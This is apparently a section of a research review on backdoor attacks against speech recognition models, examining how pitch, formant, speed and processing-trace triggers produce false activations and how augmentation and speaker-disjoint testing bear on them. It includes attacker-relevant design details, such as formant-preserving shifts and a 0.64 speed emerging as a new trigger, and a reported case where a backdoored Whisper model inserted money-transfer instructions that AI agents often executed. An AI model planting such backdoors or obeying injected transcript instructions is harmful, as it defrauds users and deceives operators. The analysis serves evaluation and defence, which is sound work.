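No threshold works well for both sexes. At 200 Hz the backdoor misses a third of men and activates falsely for a third of women. At 300 Hz it doesn't activate falsely for women, but it misses nearly all men and would still activate falsely for some children.

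The same reasoning can test whether real backdoors depend on pitch alone. Cai and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 model trained on the full PBSM trigger gave the target label to 65% of clips that had the five-semitone shift but not the tone. If the model relied only on a pitch threshold, and half the speakers were men and half women, the threshold would have to be about 180 Hz to include that many clips. But about 32% of natural voices are above 180 Hz, so the model would have mislabelled roughly a third of ordinary speech, whereas its benign accuracy fell by only 0.26 percentage points. People may say single commands at a different pitch from the one they use for reading, but that could hardly explain the gap. The model must have used some other property of the shifted clips, either alongside pitch or instead of it.

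### Resonances and traces of processing

One such property is the position of the formants, which a simple pitch shifter moves along with the pitch. In natural speech, formants differ much less between men and women than pitch does. The table shows the calculated effect of each transformation on the average pitch and third formant measured in the reading recordings.

| Voice | Pitch | Third formant |
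|---|---|---|
| Average man | 123 Hz | 2,512 Hz |
| Average man, raised five semitones | 165 Hz | 3,354 Hz |
| Average man, raised ten semitones | 220 Hz | 4,477 Hz |
| Average woman | 189 Hz | 2,764 Hz |
| Average woman, raised five semitones | 253 Hz | 3,690 Hz |
| Average woman, slowed to 0.8 by resampling | 151 Hz | 2,211 Hz |

After a ten-semitone shift, the man's pitch is within the normal range for women, but his third formant is 6.3 standard deviations above the women's average. A model that uses both cues can easily tell the shifted voice from a woman's. After a five-semitone shift, his third formant is only 2.2 standard deviations above that average, so some women's voices could come close.

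Children could be more at risk of false activation. Their voices are higher-pitched than adults', and their shorter vocal tracts give them higher formants. Raising a woman's voice by five semitones also raises its formants and brings its pitch to about 253 Hz, close to that of many children. A model might not be able to distinguish her shifted voice from a child's by pitch and formants alone.

The attacker's choice of software matters because some pitch shifters keep the formants in place. A man's voice raised this way would keep its third formant at 2,512 Hz, less than one standard deviation below the women's average, so it would be much harder to tell from a natural woman's voice.

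Traces left by pitch-shifting software, such as smeared consonants, are a better cue for the attacker than pitch because no natural voice has them. A backdoor that relied on these traces would not be activated by the naturally high voices of women, children or angry people. It might also miss fewer triggered recordings, since the software leaves traces on low voices as well as high ones. However, the attacker would have to keep using software that leaves similar traces.

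False activations would then come from processed recordings. Someone might send a transcription service a lecture they had slowed down with the same time-stretching algorithm, or speak through a voice changer. Such recordings are probably rarer than high voices, but a test on natural speech would not reveal these false activations.

### Slowing speech to 0.8

Slowing a recording to 0.8 times its original speed reduces the average very old adult's speech from 4.8 syllables per second to 3.84. If rates in that group are normally distributed, about 8.5% of very old adults naturally speak more slowly than that. The same slowing reduces the speech of someone who speaks at 6 syllables per second to 4.8, the average for very old adults, so a backdoor that responded only to slow speech would not respond to that recording.

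The overlap is smaller among people reading the same text in the same language. An average Mandarin reader slowed to 0.8 times normal speed would speak at 4.09 syllables per second, 3.2 standard deviations below the group's average. But people also change speed from one situation to another. Hebrew speakers averaged 5.25 syllables per second when reading and 4.21 when answering questions, almost exactly 0.8 times their reading speed.

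Speed Master's experiments with LibriSpeech used recordings of people reading books. A backdoor that responded only to the number of syllables per second could pass every test on read speech and still activate often in conversation. However, a model that had learned to detect the uniform stretch that software produces might not respond to a naturally slow speaker.

Slowing by resampling also lowers the pitch and formants, but this doesn't always produce an unnatural voice. The slowed female voice in the table has a pitch one standard deviation above the average man's and a third formant 1.4 standard deviations below his. This combination is unusual, but some men probably have it. If such a man also spoke slowly, his speech would have all three main properties that the transformation produces.

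### The cost of false activation

In *You Are the Trigger*, a backdoored Whisper-medium model that responds to Judi Dench's natural voice also output the attacker's phrase for 1.7% of other people's clips. At that rate, a household that gives a device 20 commands a day would activate the backdoor by accident about once every three days.

Accidental activations can outnumber deliberate ones. If an attacker used a trigger once in every 10,000 utterances, a backdoor with a false activation rate of 1.7% would activate by accident about 170 times for each attack. The owner would be far more likely to discover the backdoor through ordinary users than through the attacker.

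How quickly the owner notices the backdoor depends on the model's output. Users would immediately report a transcript containing "I am hacked", but a keyword spotter outputting "left" when someone says "stop" seems like an ordinary mistake. Even the clean ResNet-18 model that Cai and colleagues trained misclassified about 49 clips in 1,000.

The damage also depends on what happens to the output. In another experiment in *You Are the Trigger*, the backdoored Whisper-medium model ended Dench's transcripts with an added instruction to transfer $5,000. The researchers passed these transcripts to AI agents that controlled a simulated bank account. The agents carried out between 47.9% and 82.3% of the inserted instructions, depending on the language model they used. Whisper-medium also added the instruction to 1.7% of other people's transcripts. If the agents carried out those instructions at the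 same rates, 1,000 ordinary utterances would lead to 8 to 14 transfers, worth $40,000 to $70,000.

The 1.7% is a rough estimate because each model was tested on only 80 clips from other speakers. Even if none of 80 independent clips activated a backdoor, the true false activation rate could plausibly be as high as 3.7%. Several clips from one person are less informative than the same number from different people, so the real uncertainty is greater.

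An average false activation rate also doesn't show which speakers are affected. When a trigger resembles a type of voice, the same people set off the backdoor repeatedly. In one group tested with Dench's backdoor, two speakers accounted for all the false activations. An everyday sound used as an additive trigger, as in the experiments by Xin and colleagues, can instead set off the backdoor for anyone near it.

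Benign accuracy puts only a loose limit on how often a backdoor fires by mistake on people with naturally high voices. With PBSM, it fell by at most 0.36 percentage points on the ten-word task. If false activations on high-voiced speakers caused the whole drop, and those speakers supplied 5% of the test clips, the backdoor would have fired on about 7% of their clips.

### Which experiments could have found these failures

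A speaker-disjoint test uses only people whose voices are absent from the training data. Without this separation, a test can underestimate false activation. Suppose someone with a naturally high voice has ten clips in a dataset. If a random split sends 64% of the clips to training, the chance that none of the ten goes there is about 1 in 27,000. The model therefore almost certainly trains on correctly labelled examples of that person's natural voice, but it has no such examples from a high-voiced stranger who later buys the device.

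The table shows how far the main experiments tested for differences between speakers.

| Attack | People in the test | Results by speaker, sex or accent | False activation on speech resembling the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| JingleBack | Split by speaker not reported | None | Not tested |
| PBSM and VSVC | Split by speaker not reported | None | Not tested |
| RSRT | Split by speaker not reported | None | Not tested |
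| Speed Master | Same as in training | By target speaker | Not tested |
| VCAttack, speaker models | Same as in training | By imitated voice | 0% on real recordings of the imitated people |
| EmoBack | Same as in training | By sex of target speaker | Same as the success rate |
| GDBACK | Same as in training | By target speaker | Only ordinary clean speech tested (0.20%) |
| *You Are the Trigger* | Target's voice from new sessions, other people absent from training | By target, and by sex, accent and similarity of other speakers | Tested on similar voices |

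Closed-set speaker identification requires the same people in training and testing, but researchers could also leave some people out of training and count how often the system identifies them as the target. Keyword spotting can be tested on people who weren't in the training data. Koffas et al. and Cai et al. describe how they set up their datasets but don't say whether the training and test sets had different speakers. Yao et al. leave tests in other speaker scenarios to future work.

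JingleBack's TIMIT test was too small to compare speakers. It used 240 clips from 24 people, so a 20% test set would contain about 48 clips, or two per person.

EmoBack is the only attack in the table with a statistical test for a sex difference in success. Schoof and colleagues compared success rates for male and female targets, the people whose names the model outputs, and found no significant difference (p = 0.93). They conclude that the triggers work regardless of features such as pitch that differ between the sexes. But the test didn't compare the speakers whose emotional speech activates the backdoor, so it can't show whether women activate it as reliably as men. It also pooled results from different models, emotions and datasets, and the wide variation in their success rates could have hidden a moderate difference.

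Cai and colleagues recognise that similar timbres can cause false activation. But when selecting voiceprints, they compare the trigger voices only with each other, not with the voices of people in the training data or likely users of the device.

Researchers could reanalyze the pitch experiments by measuring the original pitch of every test clip and reporting success separately for low, medium and high voices. If the model responds to pitch, most misses should come from low voices and most false activations from high ones.

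### Augmentation as a source of clean counterexamples

Augmentation, the practice of randomly altering training clips, often includes small changes in speed or pitch. The altered clean clips keep their correct labels, so a trigger that uses similar changes may not be rare enough to work.

The protection depends on the augmentation's range. Suppose an attacker slows 600 of 100,000 recordings to 0.8 times their original speed and gives them the target label. Augmentation changes these recordings along with the clean ones.

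| Speeds used in augmentation | Final speeds of clean recordings | Final speeds of poisoned recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.72, 0.80 and 0.88 |
| 0.8, 1.0 and 1.25 | 0.80, 1.0 and 1.25 | 0.64, 0.80 and 1.0 |

Speeds of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 are a common choice, but they produce no clean copies as slow as 0.8, so every recording at that speed still has the target label. The wider range produces 99,400 clean copies at 0.8 and only 600 poisoned ones, which makes that speed almost useless as a trigger. But it also creates 600 poisoned copies at 0.64 and no clean ones. The model could learn 0.64 as a new trigger, and an attacker who guessed that this had happened could use it by slowing recordings to that speed.

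Mild augmentation mainly covers small changes, which make weak triggers anyway. A developer who shifts clips by up to two semitones has no clean examples of a five- or ten-semitone shift. Stronger augmentation covers more triggers but makes the ordinary task harder, because even people have trouble recognising strongly shifted words.

Even mild augmentation could weaken a backdoor that relies on traces left by audio processing. If the developer uses the same time-stretching algorithm as the attacker, many clean recordings acquire similar traces under their correct labels. The model then has to rely on the size of the speed change. This would make the backdoor less selective, because people can naturally speak slowly but can't produce the traces.

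None of the experiments on pitch, speed or rhythm triggers compares models trained with and without augmentation that covers the trigger. The closest test is in *GhostWord* (2026), a paper on an attack against transcription systems. *GhostWord* fine-tuned models on Lithuanian speech with added noise, reverberation, speed changes and SpecAugment, which hides random parts of the spectrogram. The attack's success rate fell slightly, but the models still learned the backdoor.

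That result is weak evidence about transformations, because *GhostWord* uses a fixed added pattern. Random noise and changes of speed never create that pattern in a clean recording, so they supply no counterexamples. *GhostWord* attributes the attack's survival partly to the pattern staying constant while the noise varied. But changing the speed of a clean recording can reproduce a speed trigger.

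The results of Cai and colleagues are also faint evidence that augmentation protects against triggers that transform speech. One of their four keyword spotters, EAT, came from research on using stronger augmentation. On the ten-word task, it was the most resistant of the four to JingleBack, PBSM and VSVC, which succeeded 87.4%, 90.1% and 92.3% of the time. But PIBA, a short added sound, succeeded 97.3% of the time on EAT, more often than on the other three networks. Protective augmentation would produce this pattern. On the thirty-word task, however, PIBA also succeeded least often on EAT, and Cai and colleagues do not say whether they trained EAT with augmentation, so the network's design could equally explain the difference.
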